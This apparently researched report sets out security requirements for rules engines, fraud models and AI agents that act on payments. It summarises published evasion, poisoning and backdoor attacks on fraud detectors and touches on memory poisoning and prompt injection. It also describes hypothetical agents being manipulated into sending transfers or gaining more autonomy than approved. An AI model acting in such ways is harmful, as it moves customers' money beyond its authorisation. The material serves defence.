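# Security requirements for AI systems that act automatically on financial transactions

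## From alerts on a dashboard to automatic action on payments

Transaction monitoring means checking payments for signs of fraud, money laundering or error. Banks, card issuers and payment firms use software for this because no staff could read millions of payments a day. In much of banking, the software sends alerts to a dashboard, where an analyst looks into each flagged payment and decides what to do. Firms also connect the software to their payment systems so that it can hold or decline a payment, release one that was waiting, freeze an account, refund a customer or send money onward.

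In this report, an *acting system* is one whose output changes a transaction or an account without a person making the change. It may or may not contain AI. Its security requirements are the conditions it must meet before a bank lets it handle money, and they depend on what the system is allowed to do, what data it reads and how quickly its output takes effect.

### One payment, from start to finish

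Suppose a customer's banking app sends $4,800 at 11.40 p.m. to a payee added six minutes earlier. The bank has no record of the phone, and the customer's transfers rarely exceed $200. The payment reference is "deposit for flat". The sender could be a thief with a stolen password, a victim following a fraudster's instructions over the phone, or a customer paying a real deposit.

The payment begins with *initiation*, when whoever holds the phone gives the instruction and the bank checks that person's identity. A system can already step in at this stage by showing a warning, requiring a second proof of identity or refusing the login.

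In the next stage, *authorisation*, the payer's bank checks the balance, the customer's limits and the risk of fraud, then decides whether to honour the instruction. A system can hold or decline the payment during authorisation, which is the last stage at which the payer's bank controls the money on its own.

In *clearing*, the two banks exchange the details of the payment and work out how much one owes the other. The payee's bank can then reject the payment, or accept it and delay crediting its customer's account. Next, in *settlement*, the banks transfer the money between themselves, usually across accounts at a central bank. Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can undo the payment without the recipient's cooperation or a legal process. After that point, systems at the payee's bank can still freeze the receiving account if the money is there, and systems at the payer's bank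 can ask for the money back or refund the customer from the bank's own funds.

Card payments spread these stages out. The card issuer approves or declines within seconds while the shopper stands at the till, and clearing and settlement follow later, often a day or more. An instant payment squeezes all of it into seconds, under deadlines that leave little room for second thoughts. (In some instant schemes the banks square up among themselves later in the day, but the recipient can spend the money at once, which is the part a thief cares about.)

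Releasing a held payment is also an intervention. A system that can release held payments can release a fraudulent one, and the money is then as lost as if the payment had never been held. People tend to focus instead on the risk of wrongly blocking payments.

### Three kinds of system, one suspicious transfer

*Rule-based monitoring* applies conditions that people write. Suppose the bank has a rule that holds any payment above $3,000 to a payee added less than 24 hours ago. The $4,800 transfer meets both conditions, so the rule holds it, and will hold every payment like it until someone edits the rule. Anyone at the bank can read the rule and work out what it will do. A fraudster can also work it out with a little experimenting, then send two transfers of $2,400, which the rule doesn't hold. Nacha, which writes the rules for the American ACH bank-transfer network, lists splitting transactions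 and manipulating their timing among the ways to get past static rules in its paper *Artificial Intelligence*.

A *scoring model* learns from past transactions instead. During training, engineers give it old payments labeled as fraud or not, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs reliably match those labels. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) includes a wide range of techniques in this family, from logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to neural networks with many layers. For the late-night transfer, the model might take in the amount relative to the customer's history, the age of the payee, the unknown phone, the hour, and how many other customers have paid the same account this week, then output a number such as 0.93.

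The model only produces a number, so the bank has to add a threshold, a rule written by a person, such as "hold everything above 0.90". An acting system of this kind therefore combines a model and a rule, and either can be wrong. The model works better on the split payment, since two transfers of $2,400 to a new payee are still unusual for this customer. However, nobody can tell from its parameters which payments it will stop.

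An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that reads material, chooses steps and calls software tools to carry them out. The bank gives it a goal, such as resolving suspicious payments, and access to some tools. Faced with the $4,800 payment, the agent might look up the phone's history, then read the customer's recent chat with the support desk and find a question about raising the transfer limit to pay a landlord. It might then message the customer to ask for confirmation, receive a "yes, that's me" and release the payment. That would be sensible if the customer wrote the reply, but not if the thief has the phone and wrote it instead.

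*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, contrasts the systems by their consistency. The supervised models that screen for fraud are generally static. Developers refresh them periodically, and between refreshes the same inputs produce the same output. Generative models sample from probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An agent adds tools and a chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the last, so on a second run it might never open the support chat.

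Real deployments mix the three. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes one at a large international bank in its consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The bank's agent looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and proposes detection rules, which fraud analysts review and approve before they go live. The approved rules then act on payments, but the agent never does so directly. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year before. It is hard to know how much of that fall is due to the agent, since fraud losses change for many reasons and the comparison is only with the previous year.

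### What the errors look like in numbers

The example from here on is an invented bank that handles 2,000,000 instant payments a day. Of these, 400 are fraudulent and average $1,000, so fraudsters try to take $400,000 a day. The bank's scoring model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate payments.

A *false positive* is a legitimate payment that the system treats as fraudulent, and a *false negative* is a fraudulent payment that it treats as legitimate. The model catches 80% of the 400 frauds, or 320, and misses the other 80, which are false negatives. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 1,999,600 legitimate payments, which gives about 2,000 false positives.

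| Payments per day | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Legitimate | about 2,000 | about 1,997,600 | 1,999,600 |
| Total | about 2,320 | about 1,997,680 | 2,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Here it is 320 ÷ 2,320, or about 14%. For every fraudulent payment the model catches, it also flags about six payments from honest customers.

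This surprises people who have not met it before, and the cause is simply that fraud is rare. With *c* for the share of fraud caught, *F* for the number of frauds, *w* for the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged and *L* for the number of legitimate payments:

precision = (*c* × *F*) ÷ (*c* × *F* + *w* × *L*)

*L* is some 5,000 times as large as *F*, so precision depends mainly on *w*, even though *w* is small. A model that caught every fraud, with the same *w*, would raise precision only to about 17%. Halving *w* to 0.05% instead would raise it to about 24%. Overall accuracy is useless as a measure here, because the bank's model classifies 99.9% of payments correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would reach 99.98% and stop no fraud.

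If the 2,320 daily flags go to a dashboard and each takes an analyst ten minutes, the bank needs about 48 people working eight-hour shifts to review them. Analysts will clear the 2,000 false alerts without the customers ever knowing. But these are instant payments, so the money has usually gone by the time an analyst opens one of the 320 correct alerts. Holding flagged payments automatically keeps up to $320,000 a day from thieves, which is a strong reason to let the system act. However, it also means that about 2,000 customers a day find that a legitimate payment has not arrived, which adds up to about 730,000 cases a year.

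### When the output is the action

Both arrangements use the same model, with 14% precision, but its mistakes have different consequences. A false positive on the dashboard takes an analyst ten minutes to review. In the acting system, it can immediately block a customer's rent payment, before anyone at the bank knows. The system can also release a fraudulent payment before anyone knows, and the bank cannot correct that mistake by apologising and resending the payment, as it can with a blocked one.

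Software that holds, releases or refunds payments needs credentials that let it make changes in the bank's payment systems, whereas software that feeds a dashboard needs only permission to read data. Anyone who takes over the acting software or steals its credentials can make the same changes. AI agents may be connected to many systems, and the Financial Stability Board warns that a compromised or malfunctioning agent can disrupt the databases, programming interfaces and other agents to which the bank has connected it.

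A payer chooses the amount, time, payee and reference text of a payment, which gives a fraudster control over some of the system's input. The fraudster can shape a transaction so that the detector misclassifies it (evasion), corrupt the examples from which the model learns (poisoning), or write text that a language model follows as an instruction (prompt injection). These attacks also work against a dashboard, but the attacker must then deceive an analyst as well before money moves, whereas manipulating the input is enough when the system acts automatically.

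Besides clearing alerts, the analyst could notice when something had broken. A person who sees the fortieth strange alert in an hour, all from the same supermarket chain, will suspect a fault and call someone. A system that acts automatically needs engineers to build in a similar check. The example bank processes about 23 payments a second on average, and a faulty setting applies to every one of them until someone notices. The Financial Stability Board lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the common misconceptions about AI. A tired person clicking "approve" two hundred times a shift is a weak safeguard, but removing that person still leaves the bank with one fewer check.

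### What AI adds, and what it does not

None of the above needs AI. Card issuers have long used fixed rules to decline payments automatically, which is often why a shopper's card fails abroad. Quick and colleagues point out that financial firms have used predictive models for decades, including for fraud screening, and that trading bots already execute investment transactions on their own within set boundaries. A mistyped rule can do serious harm. If someone enters a limit of $30 instead of $3,000, the bank will hold many ordinary payments.

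For security, the important distinction is whether a system only shows alerts or also acts on payments. If an old rules engine acts on payments, a bank is wrong to exempt it from scrutiny just because it doesn't use AI.

AI makes automatic action harder to predict. A reviewer can list in advance what a system with a few hundred rules will do, though overlapping rules make this tedious. Nobody can do this for a scoring model with hundreds of inputs, so the bank can only test it on samples of payments and estimate how often it goes wrong. Sampling is more difficult with an agent. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and err at any of them, and that some wrong actions may show up only once the agent is live. Quick and colleagues add that testing each component separately may not show how the agents in a system will behave together.

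Retraining can also change how the system treats the same payment. After the example bank retrains its scoring model on fresh data, a payment that scored 0.88 last week may score 0.91 and cross the threshold, even though the customer and the threshold haven't changed. Suppose the new version still catches 80% of the fraud but flags 0.2% of legitimate payments, up from 0.1%. False positives double to about 4,000 a day and precision drops to about 7%. The fraud team, which monitors the catch rate, wouldn't notice because that rate is still 80%.

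For agents, the change may come from outside the bank. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows that run on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by another company. The Financial Stability Board warns that these suppliers may swap the underlying model without adequate notice, that a version change can degrade performance, and that reverting can be difficult or impossible. Even if the model stays the same, an engineer who gives the agent a new tool has, for security purposes, deployed a different system. The Board's final text of October 2026, quoted by PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that what agents do can change when they "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts".

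The June draft suggested that firms might treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board dropped the idea from the final version, as CNA reports in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and now tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This warning seems right, because a manager can guess roughly how a new clerk will misunderstand an instruction from having made similar mistakes, but that experience is a poor guide to how an agent will misunderstand one.

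### How many firms use agents

When the Financial Stability Board published its draft in June, Reuters reported that 52% of financial-sector respondents to the Cambridge survey had actively adopted agentic AI (carried by TechCentral, 2026). The 52% comprises 23% at the more advanced stages of "scaling or transforming" and 29% running pilots.

That survey covered 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (younger, technology-led firms) and 149 were traditional institutions. They included banks, payment companies, insurers, asset managers and crypto businesses, and 37% had fewer than 50 staff. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the Cambridge Centre says that those more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. The 52% therefore probably overstates use across the industry, by an unknown amount.

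Fintechs reported more adoption than traditional institutions, 57% against 45%, but most of that gap comes from pilots. Past the pilot stage, the figures are 25% and 23%. The Cambridge Centre also cites a separate report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which found that 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. NVIDIA sells hardware for such systems and so has an interest in reporting high adoption, but its figure is close to the Cambridge 23%. More than a fifth seems a fair estimate for the kind of firms that answer such surveys.

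Quick and colleagues found that firms also use "agent" for systems that only give advice and cannot act, which makes real adoption hard to gauge. The Cambridge question covered agents in any function, including writing code and answering customers. The share of firms in that sample whose agents act on payments beyond a pilot is therefore at most 23%, and very likely much smaller.

In the same survey, 57% of firms were at least piloting some type of AI for fraud detection. The Financial Stability Board says that banks and payment providers of various sizes widely use machine learning to prevent payment fraud in real time. Many of the systems that already act on payments will be fraud models of this kind or simple rules, which counts of AI agents leave out.

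## List every action the system can take and what each can cost

Securing the system starts with listing everything it can do to a payment or an account, whether it is an old rules engine, a fraud model or an AI agent. This list, the *action inventory*, records for each action who is harmed if the system gets it wrong, how much one mistake can cost, and who can reverse the action and by when.

Many banks already keep an inventory of their AI. According to the Financial Stability Board, some large international banks use dedicated software to record each system's purpose, risk rating, owner and approvals, while some banks with less AI use spreadsheets. For agents, some banks also record the tools each one can use. That helps, but a tool's name may not show what an agent can do with it. A tool called "payments" might let an agent look up, cancel or send a payment, and each of these actions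 needs its own entry.

The Board also warns that an agent with a minor task can still do serious harm if it has wide access to systems or sensitive data. The inventory should therefore start from what the system can access rather than its assigned task. Some banks reuse one agent for several jobs and record the risks of the agent itself as well as those of each job. Recording the agent's own risks is useful because one that answers questions for one department and issues refunds for another may be able to do both in either department.

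### An inventory for the example bank

Suppose the example bank's system can take every action below, and the payment software refuses any instant payment above $10,000.

| Action | Who bears the harm of a mistake | Largest loss from one action | Who can undo it, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read payment and customer data | Customers whose details leak | Every record the system's login can open | Nobody, once a copy has left the bank |
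| Score a payment | Nobody, until another action uses the score | None directly | The bank, until something acts on the score |
| Order the analysts' queue | Victims of the frauds near the bottom | $10,000 | An analyst, until the hold runs out |
| Close an alert | The fraud victim, or the bank if it refunds the victim | $10,000 | An analyst, until settlement finality |
| Ask for extra authentication | Honest customers who can't pass the check | The cost of missing a payment | Staff, by checking identity another way before the payment is due |
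| Hold a payment | The honest payer and the payee | The cost of paying late | Staff, until the payment is due |
| Decline a payment | The honest payer and the payee | The cost of missing a payment | The customer, by paying again before the due date |
| Freeze an account | The customer and anyone who depends on the account | Use of the whole balance and of new income, plus what follows from unpaid bills | Staff, at any time, but not the consequences |
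| Release a held payment | The fraud victim, or the bank if it refunds the victim | $10,000 | The payer's bank, until settlement finality |
| Change a payee or a limit | The account holder, or the bank | The whole balance, if the limit no longer binds | Staff, until a payment uses the new details |
| Refund a customer | The bank | $10,000 | The bank, while the money is still in the account and the law allows it |
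| Send money | Whoever owns the paying account | $10,000 | The payer's bank, until settlement finality |
| Change the system's own thresholds or exemption lists | Any customer | No fixed limit | Staff can restore the setting at once, but not the payments it let through |

The $10,000 entries come from a limit that software enforces. The average fraud at this bank is only $1,000, but that is the wrong number to enter, because an attacker who gains control of the system will choose the largest payment available. If nothing enforces a limit, the entry should be the whole balance of the account. (Who pays for a fraud also depends on refund rules, which differ by country and type of payment.)

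The size of a payment is a poor guide to the harm done by blocking it. If the bank wrongly releases a $900 payment, somebody loses $900, but if it wrongly holds a $900 rent payment, the tenant may lose nothing, pay a late fee or, in a bad case, lose the flat.

The last row needs the most care, because a single change affects every later payment. If the system raises its threshold so high that it flags nothing, the 320 frauds a day it used to catch go through, which costs another $320,000 a day. If it lowers the threshold until it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments, it stops about 20,000 honest customers a day. An exemption list is worse in one respect, because a thief needs to add only the account that receives the stolen money, barely changing the overall figures. Proposing a rule for analysts to approve, as the agent in the Financial Stability Board's case study does, is a much smaller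 power and belongs in a separate row.

Whoever is listed in the last column has to be able to do the job. If all 2,000 customers whose payments the example bank wrongly holds each day phone to complain, and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls will take 500 hours a day, which is the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If the bank has ten people on that phone line, it can't reverse most of the holds in time, even though it could reverse any one of them.

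Engineers can sometimes add a stage to an irreversible action at which the system can still back out. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by experts from European financial firms, recommends a two-phase commit for these actions. The software first prepares the change in every system involved, then makes it final only once all of them have confirmed they are ready. The paper also recommends undo paths, such as a second transaction that offsets the first. An undo path needs its own row in the inventory, because taking back a refund is also an action and can affect the wrong person.

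### Authority in harmless-looking functions

Ranking alerts determines which ones go unread when there are too many for the analysts. Suppose the example bank has 24 analysts for its 2,320 daily alerts, and each can read 48 in a shift. Together they read 1,152, and the 1,168 ranked lowest go unread.

A setting that may be in another system determines what happens to the unread alerts. If the bank automatically releases held payments that nobody has reviewed within four hours, the ranking system in effect releases about half of all flagged payments. If only a tenth of the 320 frauds end up in the unread half, 32 of them go through, or $32,000 a day at the average amount. If the bank instead declines unreviewed payments, the ranking system in effect blocks customers' payments. Either way, the ranking affects which payments go through, which its designers probably never intended.

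Closing an alert can release money more directly. In many designs the alert is the only thing holding the payment, so changing the alert's status to "no fraud" sends the money. An AI agent that closes obvious false alarms may save analysts a lot of time, but it can also release any payment in the queue. Merging duplicate alerts can also release a payment, if the software closes one of the two alerts and this lifts the hold on a second, different payment.

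Actions that don't directly move money can matter as much as those that do. If an AI support agent can update a customer's phone number, it can redirect the codes that the bank texts to confirm payments. The cost listed for "update contact details" should therefore be the loss from any payments those codes could confirm, which could be everything in the account.

The EFR paper describes a hypothetical customer-service agent with a "refund tool". An attacker manipulates the agent into sending a large transfer to an outside account. A refund ought to go back to the customer who paid, but if the agent can fill in the destination account, the tool can also send payments to other people. The paper proposes that separate software refuse any refund that changes the destination or exceeds a set amount.

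The rows are also worth checking in combination. An agent that can only change limits cannot steal anything by itself, and neither can one that can only send payments below the limit to approved payees. An agent that can do both, and can also approve payees, can empty an account.

### Finding out what the system can actually do

The design document is a poor source for this list. Engineers write it before launch and then add permissions to the system, often to fix something urgent, and few people remove them later. EFR warns that agents can likewise end up with more autonomy than anyone approved.

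A more reliable method starts with the credentials. The security team lists every login, key and access token that the system uses, including any rights it inherits from a group, then looks up what those credentials permit in each connected system. A scoring model that only needs to place holds might use an account in the "payment operations" group, whose members can also release payments and edit limits. If two systems share a login, each has all of its permissions, and the logs won't show which one acted. EFR recommends a separate identity for each agent, with stricter rules for tools that change something than for tools that only read.

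Someone then has to read the interfaces to see which values the system can supply to each operation its credentials can call. This is how they would find a refund tool that lets the system choose where the money goes. It also helps to trace the system's output beyond the first connection. A fraud model may have no access to payments but write a nightly file that another program uses to decline them. An agent may be unable to send money itself but able to ask a second agent to send it.

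Finally, an engineer can use the AI system's credentials in a test copy of the payment system and attempt every action the design rules out. If the engineer can release a payment, for example, the team either adds "release" to the inventory or removes the permission and tests again. Logs from live operation also help, and the Financial Stability Board suggests monitoring them for agents that query databases or customer records beyond what their task needs. But logs don't show permissions the system has never used, and an attacker may want one of those.

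### Is blocking the safe direction?

Some kinds of mistaken blocking can do serious harm, as Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic showed. A short hold on a single payment is mostly safe, because the bank can still send the payment later.

The bank paid out benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. In the summer of 2020, many more cardholders than before reported thefts from their cards. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the bank had previously investigated such claims through steps like comparing the withdrawal location with the customer's address, looking at cash-machine footage or contacting the customer. On 28 September, it began running the claims through an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically rejected it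 without further investigation and froze the account.

This was a simple automated filter rather than AI. The CFPB described it as "a simple set of flags" in its press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The filter worked on customers' claims about payments, not on the payments themselves, but it froze accounts automatically, so it was still a system that acts.

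According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), any claim about a cash-machine withdrawal made with a PIN met the first indicator, and the bank ran the filter on every incoming claim. If a thief copied a customer's card and PIN and used them to withdraw cash, the customer would therefore meet the indicator just by reporting the theft.

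A frozen account could neither pay out money nor receive new benefits. The CFPB found that customers went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills or ran up late fees, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. By June 2021 the bank had used the filter to reject about 188,000 claims from customers the regulator considered wrongly refused.

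The bank generally told customers in California who wanted a freeze reversed to prove their identity again through the state's employment department. In August 2020 that department was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The bank had been in contact with the department all summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on. The bank made exceptions only for customers whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

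From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity directly to the bank. The filter kept rejecting claims, but the customers it affected now had a better way to regain their money. This is a good reason to give each kind of block its own row that states how a customer can lift it.

The bank also applied the filter to old claims. In California it reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had already investigated and paid, and until at least December 2021 it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked. For about two months in late 2020, the system failed to freeze the accounts it flagged. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of them around 17 December.

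The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million for failing to investigate claims properly and for other faults in the programme. The OCC also ordered the bank to compensate customers for harm that included wrongful freezes and blocks. The CFPB expected compensation to total hundreds of millions of dollars. The fines alone come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, although they also covered other failings, such as slow investigations. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

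In the bank's defence, the fraud was enormous. The CFPB itself says that many criminals filed false claims, and the bank's evidence in the US District Court for the Southern District of California cited a state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. The bank argued, correctly, that no fraud strategy can catch only fraudsters. Much of the evidence is still under seal, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much theft the filter prevented. But an internal presentation from September 2020, which the CFPB quotes, acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, and called this "unmanageable" at such volume. That is a reason to act automatically, but it does not explain why the automatic action had to be a freeze that customers could hardly get lifted.

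The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, 2026), but the customers' lawsuit continues. A judge ruled in August that their main claims can go to trial on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Altshuler Berzon, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, 2026). In a similar case, U.S. Bank agreed in 2023 to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty over its own unemployment cards. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* links that case to account freezes and other security measures.

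## Trace the data the system reads and who can write to it

The action inventory lists what the system can do. The bank also needs a list of what the system reads, because a payment arrives with details the payer chose, and the payer may be a thief. For each input, the bank asks who outside the bank can influence it and what harm its disclosure would cause.

| Input | Who outside the bank can influence it | What its disclosure would cost |
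|---|---|---|
| Amount | The payer, or a thief using the payer's account | Reveals income and spending |
| Time | The same people | Little alone, but a year of times shows a person's routine |
| Payee name | Whoever named the receiving account, or the payer who typed it in | Reveals doctors, lawyers, unions and churches the customer pays |
| Payment reference | The payer, in free text, including any stranger who sends the customer money | Whatever people write there, such as addresses and medical bills |
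| Invoice | The sender, or anyone who intercepts it | Reveals prices, account numbers and signatures |
| Device data | Whoever holds the phone, or malware on it | Reveals location, and helps a thief imitate the phone |
| Customer messages | The customer, or anyone logged in as the customer | Reveals debts, illness and answers to security questions |
| Analysts' labels | Fraudsters whose payments nobody notices, and customers who lie | Shows which frauds the bank misses |
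| Watchlists | Whoever compiles them, and people who change how they spell their names | Warns suspects and embarrasses innocent namesakes |
| Vendor feeds | The vendor, anyone who supplies it with data, and anyone who breaks into it | Shows what the bank relies on, and may breach a contract |

(Watchlists name people and companies whose payments the bank must stop or examine. Vendor feeds are data the bank buys, such as a risk rating for a phone or a shop.)

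Filling in the middle column requires tracing each value back to the person who first wrote it. An agent may read a case note that bank staff wrote in the bank's own database, but if the note quotes a customer's email, an outsider wrote that part. Payment references are especially exposed because anyone who knows a customer's account number can send one cent with a message attached. The message then stays in that customer's transaction history, where an agent may read it months later.

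Influencing an input can also have a drawback for the fraudster. For example, a fraudster who shrinks a payment until it looks ordinary steals less. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, concludes that a fraudster making bank transfers fully controls only the amount and the time. The money has to go to an account the fraudster can empty, and the bank calculates how the payment compares with the customer's past ones. A detector that relies on such comparisons is harder to fool than one that relies on the amount alone, although a fraudster can still add a payee and wait a week before using it.

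### Payments shaped to look ordinary

Carminati's group measured how well evasion works against six detectors, using about a million transfers that customers of a banking group made between 2012 and 2015. Experts had removed the frauds from this data, so the researchers added artificial ones modelled on known schemes.

The researchers then acted as the thief. They trained a stand-in detector on the older transfers, tested each planned payment on it, and sent the bank's detector only the payments that passed. In the results below, the thief knew nothing about the bank's detector but had a month of each victim's payment history, which a real thief could copy after stealing a login. The thief aimed to send either 20 payments of €2,500 or 5 payments of €15,000 from each victim's account.

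| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Shaped €2,500 payments caught | Victims with at least one catch | Shaped €15,000 payments caught | Victims with at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 37% | 93% | 38% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 20% | 69% | 13% | 26% |
| Model trained on analysts' feedback | 90% | 46% | 100% | 16% | 36% |
| Neural network | 87% | 15% | 44% | 12% | 22% |
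| Logistic regression | 46% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| A system the bank used | 12% | 5% | 6% | 25% | 26% |

(A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the last.)

The random forest does far worse on shaped payments, but the columns on victims matter most for a system that acts. The model missed 63% of the €2,500 payments but caught at least one for 93% of victims, and a bank that blocks further payments after the first catch keeps the rest of the money. The reported totals for stolen money don't allow for this, so they overstate what a fast-acting bank would lose. With only five payments, the model has fewer chances to catch the thief, and it caught none of the payments for 32% of victims.

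Each detector in this experiment flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments. The example bank flags only about 0.12%, so it would probably miss more.

Giving the thief the bank's training data, or a list of the features its detector used, usually made little difference. The exception was the model trained on analysts' feedback, which missed 90% of shaped payments in one test once the thief knew its features. A thief who had a complete copy of the detector got every payment past it. Keeping the general method secret therefore does little to protect the bank, but a leak of the trained model is very serious. An internal tool that scores any payment typed into it is nearly as dangerous if a thief can use it, because the thief can test payments on the real detector without risking money.

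A thief with a cloned card rarely has the victim's payment history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a thief who lacks that history and learns by trial and error which payments get through. In a test on simulated card data, the thief could not see the history of either the card or the shop's terminal. Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 attempts and 97% of the first 4,000 got through. Against a random forest, the figures were 24% and 28%. The two detectors had caught 81% and 82% of ordinary frauds, so a bank comparing them on the usual test would have seen no reason to prefer either.

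The random forest did worse on real card payments from 2013. Even when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the fields, between 64% and 69% of 4,000 attempts succeeded. I would not use these rates as a forecast.

The researchers balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent, and they chose at random which fields the attacker controlled. Few thieves have hundreds of cards to use up while learning.

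Other published attacks would be even harder to use for theft. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked a logistic regression with full knowledge of how it worked, using the same 2013 card data, and cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. In the paper's printed example, the attack lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and shifted 28 other values that the data's publisher had scrambled for privacy. A thief at a till cannot set those 28 values directly. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates above 95% against every model it attacked, but on credit card applications, not payments.

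*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lender can wrongly conclude its loan-default model is almost immune to attack if it tests the model the wrong way. The paper compares two ways of generating attacks, with the same limit on how far each value can change. Generating attacks freely and discarding the impossible records afterwards left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. Following the data's rules from the start and changing only values a borrower controls produced 2,832.

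On a set of online payments, making attacks obey the data's rules also produced more workable attacks, but restricting the attacker to the fields a fraudster controls then suppressed them. The choice of rules changed which type of model looked most robust. An evasion success rate therefore means little unless the tester states which fields the attacker could change. The middle column of the input table lists those fields.

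The strongest defence Zeng's team tried was adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks and train the model on them with the correct labels. Trimming extreme values from the model's inputs was unreliable, which makes sense, because a fraud designed to look normal has no extreme values.

An attacker can also aim for a false positive. If a system freezes accounts automatically, someone with a grudge against a shop could get the shop's account frozen by sending it payments that look like stolen money.

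### Poisoning through the bank's own labels

A fraudster can corrupt a model's training data without breaking into the bank. Banks retrain fraud models on recent payments. Some of the labels come from analysts' verdicts, and payments that nobody complains about are labelled legitimate. A fraud that the model misses can therefore enter the next training set labelled as legitimate. An analyst who closes a correct alert by mistake, or who phones the customer and reaches the thief instead, adds the same wrong label.

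In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated an attacker who exploits the retraining of a bank's fraud model. The attacker starts with modest payments that resemble the victim's own. Once the bank has retrained its model on the payments it missed, the attacker sends larger ones, and repeats this after each retraining. The attacker never alters the labels, because the bank itself labels the missed fraud as legitimate.

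When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the detector, the bank discovered the attack between 55% and 91% of the time, depending on the setting. The thefts still averaged between €41,995 and €388,342, because the attacks could run for up to a couple of months before discovery. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and took up to a million euros from thirty victims. The researchers assume that the attacker already has a set of real bank transfers to practise on, and admit that such data is hard to obtain.

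Deleting unusual examples before training, a common defence against poisoning, fails here because the poisoned payments look like the victim's normal ones. Paladini's team instead altered legitimate payments to resemble the attacker's frauds, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. Against an attacker with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the thefts and otherwise cut the average loss by 32% to 96%. The model trained on analysts' feedback improved less and sometimes got worse.

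The defence also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. At the example bank, that would increase wrongly flagged payments from 2,000 a day to between 2,270 and 3,650. If the catch rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 14% to about 8% in the worst case.

Automatic action distorts labels even without an attacker. When the system declines a payment, the bank can't see what would have happened if it had gone through, so it relies on the customer to object. Suppose a quarter of the 2,000 customers whose payments the example bank wrongly stops each day pay some other way and never call. If the bank records those 500 payments as confirmed fraud, alongside the 320 that really are fraudulent, about 61% of its new fraud examples come from honest people. The next version of the model learns to stop more payments like theirs.

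To prevent this, the bank can record the source of each label and distinguish payments that nobody complained about from those an analyst checked. It can also wait to train on recent payments until most victims have had time to report fraud, though the model will then be slower to learn new schemes. The bank can test each new version of the model on a set of payments that experts have checked by hand and that no automatic process can change.

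Such a test may still miss a backdoor. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker can plant training examples that carry a hidden pattern. The model behaves normally until an input contains the pattern, then gives the answer the attacker wants. This is a particular concern when models or training data come from outside suppliers, because the bank's own tests are unlikely to contain the pattern.

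Agents that keep notes from one case to the next have a similar weakness. EFR warns that attackers can plant misleading information in an agent's memory, and that an agent that judges new cases by its past rejections can come to accept a steadily narrower range of cases. The input table should also list these notes and everyone who can influence them.

### When a payment reference becomes an instruction

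A payment reference can at most raise or lower a scoring model's score; it can't change the model's task. A language model, however, receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, called the context window. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) traces prompt injection to this design, which has no clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

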